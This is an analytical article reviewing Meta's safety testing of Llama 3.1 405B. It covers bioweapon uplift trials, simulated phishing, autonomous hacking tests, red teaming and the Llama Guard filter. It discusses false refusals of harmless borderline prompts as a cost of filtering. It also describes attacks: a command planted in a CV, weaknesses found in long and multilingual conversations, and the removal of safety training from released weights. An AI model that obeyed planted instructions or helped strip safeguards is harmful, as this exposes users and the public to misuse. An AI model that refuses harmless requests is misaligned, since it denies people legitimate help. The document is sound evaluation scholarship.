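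Anthropic also released more about a much smaller trial in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index comparing AI companies, describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic named the two firms that supplied participants and said that Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

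Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical or biological weapons. Meta, by contrast, treated its failure to detect uplift as support for releasing Llama 3.1 405B. A small study with an unclear result could therefore meet Meta's standard without meeting Anthropic's.

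Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a model from 2026, rates the chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta gave a single rating and did not state whether it applied before or after safeguards.

Later research rarely mentions Meta's 2024 study. Gupta and colleagues compare ten earlier uplift studies, some with ten or fewer participants, but not Meta's. The Future of Life Institute's index also lists no human uplift trial for Meta, but it lists none for OpenAI either, so it probably covers only newer models.

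### Better plans, more knowledge and success in a laboratory

Researchers have measured how much AI models help people with biological weapons by scoring written plans, by testing what people can work out or what questions they can answer, and by watching people do laboratory work. These three methods can give sharply different results, even for models of the same generation.

The largest gains have been on tests of knowledge and problem-solving. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores available, novices with models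 beat experts who had only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues disclose much that Meta does not, including weaknesses in their own study. Participants knew whether they had a model, the selection of models changed partway through, and a few people found some of the questions online. Clark points out in his newsletter (*Import AI 447*) that several of the tests had only one or two participants, which makes those results hard to rely on. On a long virology task with more participants, novices did about equally well with and without models. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably reduced how much the models could help.

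They also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. Meta's teams may have had the same difficulty. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance their groups by previous experience with language models, but Meta does not report how much experience its participants had.

Laboratory results have been far less dramatic. In the largest trial reviewed by Gupta and colleagues, Hong and others (2026) had 153 novices attempt practical biology tasks with or without models from mid-2025. Access to a model made no significant difference to the main outcome, though it helped modestly with intermediate steps. For a typical task, the researchers estimated that a model made success 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The results of an earlier pilot with ten people favoured the group with AI, but the pilot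 was too small to be conclusive.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. How much this protects against misuse is disputed, and RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* challenges the importance of tacit knowledge.

Meta's study tested only whether the model helped people write better plans. Meta's launch post describes a broader purpose, finding out whether the model could help people "plan or carry out" attacks, but no participant carried out any part of a plan. The study also did not directly test participants' knowledge. A team could learn a great deal from a model and still write a poor plan in six hours, and a good plan does not show that the team could complete the work. A planning exercise also cannot measure help that a model might give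 in the lab, such as diagnosing why a procedure had failed.

The later laboratory trials provide some support for Meta's "low risk" judgement that its own paper lacks. In those trials, 2025 models more capable than Llama 3.1 405B did not clearly increase novices' success at practical work. The 405B model therefore probably would not have turned many novices into capable laboratory workers in 2024. The trials are less informative about people who already have laboratory skills and lack only the knowledge or a plan.

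## Automated tests of hacking and phishing

Much of Meta's evidence about cyberattacks comes from tests without human participants. Wan and colleagues had language models try to deceive simulated victims, break into a practice server and exploit flaws in very small programs. They also tested how easily someone could turn the 405B model against the developers and users of an application built on it. These tests are easy to repeat and put every model in the same conditions, but they don't directly measure what a person could do with the model.

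### Simulated phishing

Spear phishing is deception aimed at a particular person, such as a message from a supposed colleague that persuades the target to open a malicious file. In Meta's test, a language model first wrote a profile of a fictional victim, including a job, interests, a location and a cultural background. The model under test then held a conversation with another model playing that victim. The attacker tried to win the victim's trust and achieve a goal such as getting the victim to install malware or reveal company secrets. A judge model scored how persuasive the attacker was and whether it had succeeded.

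Wan and colleagues ran 250 test cases for each of five models: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the judge rated 14% of the 405B model's phishing attempts as successful, compared with 24% for the smaller 70B model. It rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 as significantly more successful than the 405B model, although Wan and colleagues describe the 405B model's phishing as "similar" to that of those two models in their opening summary.

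Four people checked a sample of the judge's work by grading all five models on the same ten cases, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model was which. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, the 405B model 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53. The human scores correlated strongly with the judge's (r = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship).

This correlation supports the judge less than it may seem to, because it shows only that two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scored every conversation one point too high would still correlate perfectly with the graders. The graders also rated persuasiveness, so their ratings do not check the judge's decisions about success, which produced the 14% and 24%. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that using four graders leaves wide margins of error, and they list measuring agreement between graders as future work. *Refusal Evaluation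 in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests that use malicious coding requests, also notes that CyberSecEval 3 reports no measure of this agreement.

The larger model's worse result is odd. If both success rates come from 250 conversations, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in 200, by the author's calculation. The set-up may explain the gap instead. Llama 3 70B was both the victim and the judge, so when it was also the attacker, one model filled all three roles. It may have responded unusually well to arguments in its own style. Running the same attackers against a different victim and judge would test this. The public version of the test also uses one model as both victim and judge. Meta's instructions for that version, *Spear Phishing*, recommend manual scoring for greater accuracy.

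### What a simulated victim can show

In the simulation, the 405B model could keep up a deceptive conversation over several turns and adapt it to an invented person's interests, with no human writing the messages. The simulation cannot measure what share of real people would be deceived, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like people. They may be easier to fool because developers train chat models to be agreeable, or harder to fool because models don't get tired, distracted or worried about annoying a boss.

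Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. A link was clicked by 12% of the control group, 54% of those sent emails by human experts, 54% of those sent fully automated AI emails and 56% of those sent AI emails with human involvement. The groups, of about 25 people each, were too small to rank the last three kinds of email, but all three drew far more clicks than the control emails. The automated tool also compiled accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases. Meta's test skipped this research step because its victims were invented.

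The 54% and Meta's 14% are not comparable, because clicking a link is a much smaller step than installing malware or giving away secrets. But Heiding and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because they compared AI with human attackers, which Meta did not. A grade of "moderately persuasive" is reassuring only if attackers need to be more persuasive than that, and a model that can hold thousands of conversations cheaply could do a lot of damage with a low success rate.

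Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give a reason to worry less about AI-assisted phishing. They note that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop in attacks that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing messages was probably not what limited phishing operations, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. These figures cover phishing in general and are less informative about long, personalised conversations, where writing takes much more of an attacker's time.

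### An autonomous attack on a practice server

For the autonomous test, Wan and colleagues connected each model to a computer with standard hacking tools and gave it a Windows server to attack. The model wrote a command, software ran it and returned the output, and the cycle repeated 100 times per run. The instructions told the model to act as an expert attacker and supplied five leaked usernames and passwords, one of which worked on the target. The researchers then compared the transcripts with a list of more than 30 challenges based on the behaviour of real ransomware groups, which use software to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. They rated each challenge as low, medium or high risk.

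The 405B model was efficient at reconnaissance, finding the services and open ports on the target. It sometimes identified a weakness but never exploited one, and none of the models tested completed a high-risk challenge. The 405B model failed to turn its reconnaissance into access even with a valid password in its instructions. This suggests that either the model planned badly or the simple software around it hindered it, but the test can't show which.

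The paper's main text describes the model as unable to affect machines on the network, but its appendix reports that the 405B model and GPT-4 Turbo each completed several different medium-risk challenges and moved data around the network. The two accounts may be compatible, since the server had a public shared folder and copying files to it would not necessarily require a break-in.

Meta ran the test 23 times with the 405B model and 20 times with the 70B model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The main text of CyberSecEval 3 reports 85 runs in a passage about Llama 3, but the paper's appendix shows that this total also includes 22 runs with GPT-4 Turbo and 20 with Qwen 2.

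The number matters because a few failures cannot rule out occasional success. In the author's own worked example, each run is independent and has the same chance of success, p. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that would make 23 failures in a row only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^23 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 12%

Not all 85 runs tested the 405B model, so using the total to calculate the upper limit on its success rate would give a misleadingly low 3.5%. The true rate may be zero, but at 12% per run, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 73% of the time if nobody noticed the failures and blocked the attacker. Meta would have needed about 300 runs without a success to bring the limit below 1%. Even then, the estimate would apply only to this server, these instructions and this software. The test did not cover Linux, macOS, mobile or cloud systems.

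Language models graded these transcripts too, and Wan and colleagues found that a judge sometimes recorded a success that had not happened. Such errors would inflate the medium-risk results, but they can't explain why there were no high-risk successes. The paper's results section describes a consensus of three judge models, but its limitations section describes a single judge and lists a consensus as future work.

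### Small vulnerable programs and Google's Naptime

Wan and colleagues also gave models very short programs and asked for inputs that would solve a puzzle in the code or exploit a flaw. Some of the flaws were memory errors, in which unexpected input makes a program overwrite data it shouldn't. This is the test on which the 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23%, though the paper's results section gives the lead as 22%. Neither passage specifies whether the gap is relative or in percentage points.

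Meta did not consider this result dangerous, because the programs were tiny and, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports, the model did no better than ordinary tools without AI. Wan and colleagues gave three reasons why language models would struggle with real software: they reason poorly about programs, large programs do not fit in the text they can process at once, and the work takes many steps with feedback from analysis tools, a process the researchers describe as beyond the models' current capabilities.

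A month earlier, the Naptime project had produced evidence that models could do some of it. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, reran two sets of memory-error exercises from Meta's previous test suite, CyberSecEval 2. Meta had shown the model a program and required an immediate answer, without any written reasoning. Naptime let models reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger to inspect the program as it ran. It also checked automatically whether each answer worked. The scores below are for GPT-4 Turbo, and a score of 1 means it solved every exercise.

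| Method | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better crash detection) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The claim that Naptime improved results by up to 20 times is based on the rise from 0.05 to 1.00. Repeated attempts explain little of that rise, because 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20. The gain on advanced memory corruption is less clear-cut, because better crash detection alone raised the score for one attempt with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. Some exercises also had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and when Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best Naptime score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

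Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could affect the work of security researchers. In these exercises there is always a bug and the model knows how to reach it, whereas with real software much of a researcher's work is finding the right place to look. Their findings therefore fit Meta's view that the models of mid-2024 were no breakthrough, but they also show that the original scores greatly understated what the models could do.

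### How much Meta's tests may have missed

Naptime's published results cover only GPT and Gemini models, so multiplying the 405B model's score by 20 would not show its potential. The benefit also varied widely between models. On the buffer overflow exercises, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 after 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.19 after 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, while more capable models gained far more. The 405B model outscored GPT-4 Turbo in Meta's simple version of the exercises, so it might also have gained a lot if it could use the tools as well as GPT-4 Turbo did.

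Weak elicitation can also hide differences between models. When Glazunov and Brand reproduced Meta's method on the buffer overflow exercises, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.02 on a single attempt. With Naptime, the models scored 0.04 and 0.71. Near-zero scores for every model are poor evidence that the models pose similar risks, and Meta relied on comparisons between models in much of its cyber assessment.

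To elicit the model's abilities in the autonomous attack test, Wan and colleagues tried three sets of instructions and kept the one that worked best. But they did not fine-tune the model, give it better agent software, or ask it to reason step by step, make a plan or check its own work. Fine-tuning a model of this size is expensive, but asking for a plan takes only one sentence, and one sentence can make a large difference. In Naptime, when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence stating that the model had to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score on the buffer overflow exercises rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

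Wan and colleagues acknowledge these omissions but still rate the risk of successful autonomous attacks as low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities". The test shows only that the 405B model failed in one simple set-up.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that test scores alone cannot establish risk, because risk depends on whether criminals would adopt a tool and how much harm they could do with it. Their argument applies to reassuring scores, such as Meta's, as well as alarming ones.

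Meta's reasons for expecting models to fail on real software soon became outdated, though the evidence comes from models other than Llama 3.1 405B. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that by the end of 2024 an AI agent from Google's Big Sleep project had found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. *ExploitGym*, a newer benchmark, gives agents 898 real vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel, and the best models can turn a non-trivial fraction of them into working attacks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) found that practice networks without active defenders were becoming easier for AI agents to attack.

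### Risks to application developers and users

The rest of CyberSecEval 3 covers dangers to people who build or use products based on the model. These tests are relevant to whether developers could use the model safely, but they have little bearing on whether the release helped attackers hack other targets. Lower percentages are better.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: follows planted or forbidden instructions | 21.7% | Lower on average |
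| Code interpreter abuse: agrees to run malicious code | 10.4% or 1%, depending on the paper | 0.8% |
| Insecure code when completing a program | 30.55% | 29.84% |
| Insecure code when writing from instructions | 38.57% | 35.24% |

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, or a user tells the model to ignore the developer's rules. One of Meta's 251 test cases hides a command in a CV, to see whether the model obeys it while writing an email about the applicant. The attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 405B 21.7% of the time. That was a fairly good result by the standards of spring 2024, when *CYBERSECEVAL 2* found success rates of 25% to 50% for every model it covered. Wan and colleagues call the result comparable to other models', while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, on average, Llama 3 was more susceptible than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini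 Pro and less so than Mixtral. Prompt Guard, a filter that Meta released with the model, caught 71.4% of instructions hidden in outside content, with false alarms on 1% of harmless text.

The two figures for code interpreter abuse, 1% and 10.4%, are harder to reconcile, and neither paper explains the difference. A code interpreter lets a model run the programs it writes, and the test measures how often the model agrees to use one for an attack. At 1%, the 405B model would be nearly as safe as GPT-4 Turbo, but at 10.4% it would comply 13 times as often as GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 reduced compliance to zero on the test prompts, though they expect real attackers to find ways around it.

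The 405B model wrote insecure code slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo, and larger Llama models did so more often than smaller ones. The true rates may be higher, because Meta's automated detector missed about a fifth of the insecure code in a hand-labelled sample. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) criticise the CyberSecEval coding tests for having unclear and impractical task descriptions, and for not checking whether code is both secure and working. Without that check, the tests could favour a model whose code is harmless because it does very little.

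Meta also measured how often models agreed to help with cyberattacks. The Llama models refused about as often as their competitors, and complied more often with milder requests, such as scanning a network, than with more serious ones. When Llama Guard 3 screened both requests and answers, it cut the 405B model's violations by about half but also blocked 10% of harmless borderline requests.

Most of these tests used single prompts, so an attacker who adapts to each refusal would probably do better. But Meta's filters are a more convincing remedy here than against someone with a private copy of the model, because an application's developer wants the protection and so has good reason to leave the filters on.

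### Public code and attempts to reuse it

The automated tests that Wan and colleagues released include scripts for rebuilding the practice network. Meta's *Autonomous Uplift* gives the commands for running the hacking test and saving full transcripts. Meta kept the phishing, vulnerability and autonomous attack tests in the next version of the suite, CyberSecEval 4. Meta deserves credit for this openness. Glazunov and Brand had earlier been able to show that Meta's previous method understated models' abilities, and to find a flaw in the exercises, only because Meta had released the exercises.

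Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a 2026 adaptation in a public collection of AI tests, lets users choose different models as the phishing victim and judge. Its developers left out the autonomous attack because their version only simulated the results of commands and had no real machine to attack. In a small trial of the phishing test, with three conversations per model, only the two models with the lowest persuasion scores succeeded. Three conversations are far too few to establish a pattern, but a larger trial could check whether Meta's persuasion score predicts success. Outsiders cannot exactly repeat Meta's phishing test on the 405B model because Meta used an internal helpful-only version.

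## Red teaming and Meta's internal safety benchmarks

Most of the tests described so far measured what Llama 3.1 405B can do. Meta also tested whether the model would give harmful answers. A red team tried to elicit them, and Meta measured how often the model gave them in response to thousands of fixed prompts. These tests evaluated the model's safeguards, so the results apply mainly to people who use the model with those safeguards in place.

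### What red teaming can show

If one tester gets a harmful answer, the model has a weakness, however often it refuses other people. Red teaming does not measure how common such failures are, because testers don't choose prompts at random. They look where they expect trouble and return to whatever works. Fifty harmful answers in a week could come from a model that fails constantly or from one that almost never does, depending on the number of attempts and the testers' skill. A red team that finds nothing may have missed a weakness.

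Meta used red teaming mainly to find problems it could fix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes recurring exercises whose results went into the safety training examples and the benchmarks. The team had experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on AI systems), responsible AI, and integrity (the industry's term for fighting abuse on online platforms). It also included multilingual specialists who knew the integrity problems of particular countries or regions. Experts from inside and outside Meta helped list the risks in the most critical areas and focus the testing, though Meta did not name the outside experts.

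The testers began with single abilities, such as using a search tool, and later tested abilities in combination. They attacked the model through prompts, sometimes with software that carried on adversarial conversations automatically. This realistically imitates someone using a hosted chatbot, but an attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model. Meta does not mention any attempt to do that in its account of the red teaming.

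The paper gives no number of testers, hours or attempts, and no success rate. Meta had published more a year earlier. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on the previous generation, reports how many prompts each tester found per hour that made the model violate policy. For the smallest model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new candidate model also resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. The hourly figure could have fallen partly because testers ran out of ideas, but it gave readers some sign of whether it was becoming harder to make the model violate policy.

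### Where the safeguards failed

Longer conversations generally produced more harmful output than single questions. Once the model had started giving harmful answers, it could be hard to get it to refuse again. Meta expected this problem to grow as models handled longer conversations. The Llama 3.1 models can process 128,000 tokens at once, compared with 8,000 for their predecessors.

Mixing several languages also led to more violations. Languages with little safety training data were another weakness, although the model's answers in them were often too poor to be much use to an attacker. Some apparent failures involving slang were harmless because the model had misunderstood the reference. Tools such as web search created further vulnerabilities, some of which Meta describes as problems in early versions of the model.

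Meta does not report which of these weaknesses remained at release. Several attacks worked across successive training versions, particularly in combination, which suggests that retraining did not easily fix the weaknesses behind them. The paper acknowledges among its limitations that skilled testers may still get harmful content from the model. Meta automated more of its red teaming for its next generation of models. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes a system that simulates long conversations with attackers of medium skill.

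### Child safety and privacy

A separate team of child safety experts assessed whether the model could produce content that put children at risk. For Llama 3, they held new in-depth sessions, using several kinds of attack to pursue set objectives. Content specialists also looked for problems specific to particular markets. Meta used the results to train the model further and to widen its benchmarks.

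In its post on responsible release, Meta also commits to the "Safety by Design" principles published by Thorn, a child-protection charity, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit. Meta applied them by choosing its sources of training data responsibly and protecting the data from child sexual abuse material. Meta published no results from the expert sessions. Although publishing the prompts could have caused harm, failure rates from before and after the extra training would have been safe to publish.

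To test privacy, Meta gave the base models the start of passages from their training data and counted how often they continued the text word for word. For English passages of 50 tokens, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a rate of 1.13% for the 405B model, 0.60% for the 70B model and 0.47% for the 70B version of Llama 2. Meta calls these rates low and roughly level with Llama 2 "at equivalent size", but no Llama 2 model was close to 405 billion parameters. The measurement covers text of every kind, not just personal information. Testers separately tried to extract information about private individuals, but Meta did not publish what they found.

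### Two rates that pull against each other

Benchmarks can measure how often models fail by giving them all the same prompts and counting the failures. Meta wrote its own benchmarks, arguing that public ones covered too few risks and did not test some of the model's new abilities. It based the categories largely on a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that later did its own grading. The benchmarks had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or ability, including single questions and longer conversations.

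The prompts came in two types. Adversarial prompts try to get a harmful answer, either directly or with a more sophisticated attack. Borderline prompts only look harmful, like a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. They give two rates:

violation rate = answers that break a safety policy ÷ adversarial prompts

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ borderline prompts

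A model can easily score well on either violation rate or false refusal rate by doing badly on the other. One that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for developers, gives the example of a policy against helping with scams. If a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works, refusing is the safest response but the least helpful. Meta concludes that avoiding such trade-offs is "probably impossible".

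Both rates are measured on deliberately difficult prompts, so neither describes ordinary use. A false refusal rate of 20%, for example, would not mean that the model refused a fifth of ordinary requests.

Meta also optimised the model for these two rates during training, adding adversarial and borderline examples and tracking how the rates changed. Because red-team findings went into both the training data and the benchmarks, a good score may partly reflect training on prompts similar to those in the test. When Meta asked people to compare the helpfulness of different models, it guarded against this problem by withholding the prompts from the teams that built the model. The paper describes no such separation for the safety benchmarks and doesn't explain whether people or software judged the answers.

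### Comparisons with unnamed competitors

Meta compared the 405B model with two commercial systems, which it accessed over the internet, and one open model that it ran itself. It identifies them only as Competitors 1, 2 and 3. The results below come from Meta's descriptions.

| Test | Compared with | Violations by the 405B model | False refusals by the 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight languages, with Llama Guard 3 | Competitors 1 and 2 | The same or fewer | "Competitive" |
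| Languages that Competitor 3 supports, without Llama Guard 3 | Competitor 3 | Significantly fewer | More |
| Questions about long documents | Competitor 1 | Significantly fewer | More |
| Questions about long documents | Competitor 2 | Fewer | Fewer |
| Web search | Competitor 1 | Significantly fewer | Slightly more |

In three of the five comparisons, the 405B model's lower violation rate came with more false refusals, so those results may show that the model is more cautious, not necessarily better. Its clearest advantage was over Competitor 2 on long documents, where it did better on both measures. Meta reports no statistical test to support the word "significantly" and shows the absolute rates only on charts, without the numbers.

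Comparing companies that have different rules is also a problem. A competitor may allow an answer that Meta forbids, and Meta's benchmark would count that deliberate choice as a failure. Meta acknowledges this problem for safety filters in *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the technical description of its own filter, which warns that such comparisons are "not straightforward" because each filter should do better on a test that matches its own policy.

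*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges in a footnote that nobody outside Meta can reproduce these results, and gives this as the reason for hiding the competitors' names. It is reasonable not to accuse a company using evidence it can't examine, but hiding the names also prevents readers from judging whether Meta chose strong or weak competitors. Meta could still have published its own model's absolute rates, or let an outside auditor run the prompts in confidence.

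Keeping the prompts private helps prevent other developers from training their models to pass the test. Meta disclosed more about its cybersecurity tests, for which Wan and colleagues published absolute failure rates, named the rival models and released most of the prompts and code.

### What Llama Guard 3 added

Meta built the Llama Guard 3 filter by further training Llama 3.1 8B. The filter labels text safe or unsafe, using the 13 MLCommons hazard categories and one for code interpreter abuse. Developers can use it to screen users' requests, the main model's answers or both.

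*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the filter cut violations by 65% on average. That figure matches the average for eight languages when the filter screens both requests and answers. The averages in the last row are the author's own calculation.

| Language | Violations, answers screened | False refusals, answers screened | Violations, both screened | False refusals, both screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
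| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| Portuguese | −57% | +13% | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −50% | +10% | −60% | +27% |
| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
| Thai | −39% | +8% | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |
| Average | −52% | +12% | −65% | +46% |

These are changes relative to the model without a filter. If the unfiltered model gave 100 harmful answers and 100 false refusals in English, screening its answers would leave 25 harmful answers and raise false refusals to 125. Screening requests as well would leave 14 harmful answers and raise false refusals to 202. Adding the second filter would therefore prevent 11 more harmful answers but cause 77 more false refusals.

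Screening requests has a bigger drawback than screening answers because it blocks a suspicious question before the main model can answer it safely, as Meta explains in its notes on the successor, Llama Guard 4. For many developers, screening only the answers would be a better compromise.

The relative figures do not show how safe the filtered model is, because an 86% cut could take the violation rate from 20% to 2.8% or from 2% to 0.28%. The filter is weaker outside English. With both kinds of screening, about half of the violations in Italian and Thai still got through.

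On Meta's internal English test, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe answers, compared with 15.2% for GPT-4. The comparison favored Llama Guard because Meta had trained it on the hazard categories, while GPT-4 had only a written description of them. The 4.0% rate is compatible with a doubling of false refusals, since the doubling is relative and was measured on prompts that Meta chose for being easy to misjudge.

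### The 0% result for weapons

Meta also broke down the English results by type of harm. With both kinds of screening, the filter removed every violation in five categories, including sexual content and non-violent crimes. The table shows a change of 0% for indiscriminate weapons, the category that includes chemical and biological weapons.

The filter produced no visible reduction in violations on weapons prompts, the most dangerous category. Meta explains in a footnote that violations and false refusals on these prompts were already too rare for this test to measure, and warns that the true rates are not necessarily 0%.

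Meta did not publish the number of weapons prompts, so it is unclear how close to zero the true violation rates were. If Meta had divided 4,000 English prompts equally between the two types and the 13 categories, about 150 would have been adversarial prompts on weapons. With no violations in 150 prompts, the true rate for similar prompts could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence.

This result is encouraging about the model's refusals, but refusal tests don't show what information the model has learned. It therefore adds nothing to the uplift study's evidence on what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

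The smallest reduction that Meta could measure was for child sexual exploitation, where 41% of violations remained with both kinds of screening. The three reductions in that category (53%, 47% and 59%) match 9, 8 and 10 out of 17, which may mean that Meta's test contained only 17 such violations. That total is only a guess, since multiples of 17 would also fit, but if it is right, the 95% confidence interval around the 59% would run from about 33% to 82%. The smallest totals that fit the other nine categories with partial reductions are between 5 and 15, which suggests that many of the percentages come from a handful of answers.

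The perfect result for non-violent crimes should also be read with caution. That category includes hacking, as well as fraud, theft and drug offences, but when Wan and colleagues tested the same filter on requests for help with cyberattacks, it stopped only about half of the violations.

### Who the filter protects

Meta says in its model description that the Llama 3.1 models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers should add safeguards, but people who download the model can ignore this advice. The developer guide describes a default safety configuration that developers can customise, and Meta suggests turning the filter on or off for individual categories. Meta also leaves developers responsible for safe use in languages beyond the eight supported ones.

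If a company runs the filter on its customer-service chatbot, customers can't turn it off, although Meta warns that some attacks may bypass it. But someone who downloads the weights to plan a crime has good reason to run the model without the filter.

Meta compared the 405B model plus Llama Guard with two commercial systems, Competitors 1 and 2. That comparison is fair for a developer choosing what to build on. For misuse, it would be fairer to compare the 405B model without Llama Guard, which anyone running the model can leave off, with the commercial systems and their own safeguards, which users cannot simply remove. Even that would understate the difference in misuse risk, since a person with the weights can also train away the model's refusals.

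## Which version of the model was tested

On 26 July 2024, three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy argued that Meta had tested the wrong version of Llama 3.1, saying it had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". As far as the group could tell from Meta's technical report, the company had tested only the version trained to avoid dangerous behaviour. The group saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether the model could help develop biological weapons once someone had removed that training. Researchers had already removed the safeguards on Llama 2 for $200.

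In his long commentary on the release, *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) also pointed to the base version, which the Center did not mention.

The Center campaigns for binding safety standards and used the case to urge Congress to set some. Meta's papers show that the Center's complaint is wrong about the phishing test, but they don't give enough information to settle whether it is right about the weapons study, where it matters most.

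### The version used in each study

| Study | How Meta describes the 405B model | Had it been trained to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing simulation | "Helpful-only" | No |
| Hacking experiment with employees | "Unmoderated" | Unclear |
| Autonomous attack | "Unmoderated" | Unclear |
| Exploiting small programs | "Instruction tuned" | Almost certainly |
| Chemical and biological attack planning | No version given | Unknown |

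Wan and colleagues used the helpful-only version for the phishing simulation. They do not mention removing refusals from the other models, and could not easily have done so with GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison therefore favoured Llama as an attacker, but the judge still rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 as more successful, so refusal training cannot explain the 405B model's lower score.

"Unmoderated" is harder to interpret because the paper never defines it. It could mean the helpful-only version, which the same team had available. It could also mean the ordinary chat model without the Llama Guard filter. Meta's release-day safety post gives some support to this second reading, since it describes Llama Guard 3 as a "moderation model".

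The paper's other labels do little to identify the version tested. Wan and colleagues describe the Llama models in their code interpreter test as "base" models "without guardrails", but the 405B model refused roughly 90% or more of the malicious requests in that test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, noticed the contradiction and inferred that some safety training was still in place. A model with only pre-training would not refuse so consistently, so "base" in that passage probably means the chat model without added filters. The results of the hacking experiment and the autonomous attack appear under a similar heading, "without guardrail mitigations", which likewise doesn't prove that the model would not refuse.

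Little evidence suggests that refusals hindered participants in the hacking experiment. In the one exchange Meta published, a participant asks about weaknesses in a type of network printer and the model lists several. One expert complained that the model slowed things down by trying to be more helpful than necessary. Neither the published comments nor the long list of limitations mentions refusals, which would be strange if they had been common.

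In the autonomous attack, similarly, Wan and colleagues report that the model tried to exploit the server but got the commands wrong, which is a failure of skill. The most successful of the three sets of instructions they tried told the model to "Be aggressive". That may have made the model less likely to refuse, or it may just have kept it from spending all its time on reconnaissance. They don't report a count of refusals that would show which.

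The exercises with small vulnerable programs used instruction-tuned models, so the Center's description appears to be correct for these exercises. The tuning probably made little difference to the results. The exercises are short programming puzzles with no victim, and the 405B model got the best score of any model tested, which would be hard to do while refusing many of them.

Meta's account of the weapons study lists the tools teams had but refers to the models only as "Llama 3 models". The release-day post does not identify the version either. Bowen and colleagues rightly criticise Meta for this, but they overlook the technical paper's account of the study when they describe the disclosure as a single vague statement.

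Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues write in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that, to their knowledge, Meta ran its weapons evaluations without trying to remove the model's safeguards. That may be true, but like the Center's complaint, it is an inference from what Meta left out.

Meta had an early chance to clarify which version it tested. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange from the days after the release in which Jeffrey Ladish, of the research group Palisade, warned that his team could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50. Joshua Saxe, one of the researchers behind CyberSecEval 3, replied that he respected the concern and pointed to Meta's published cybersecurity paper and tests, which do not cover the weapons study.

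### When refusals change a result

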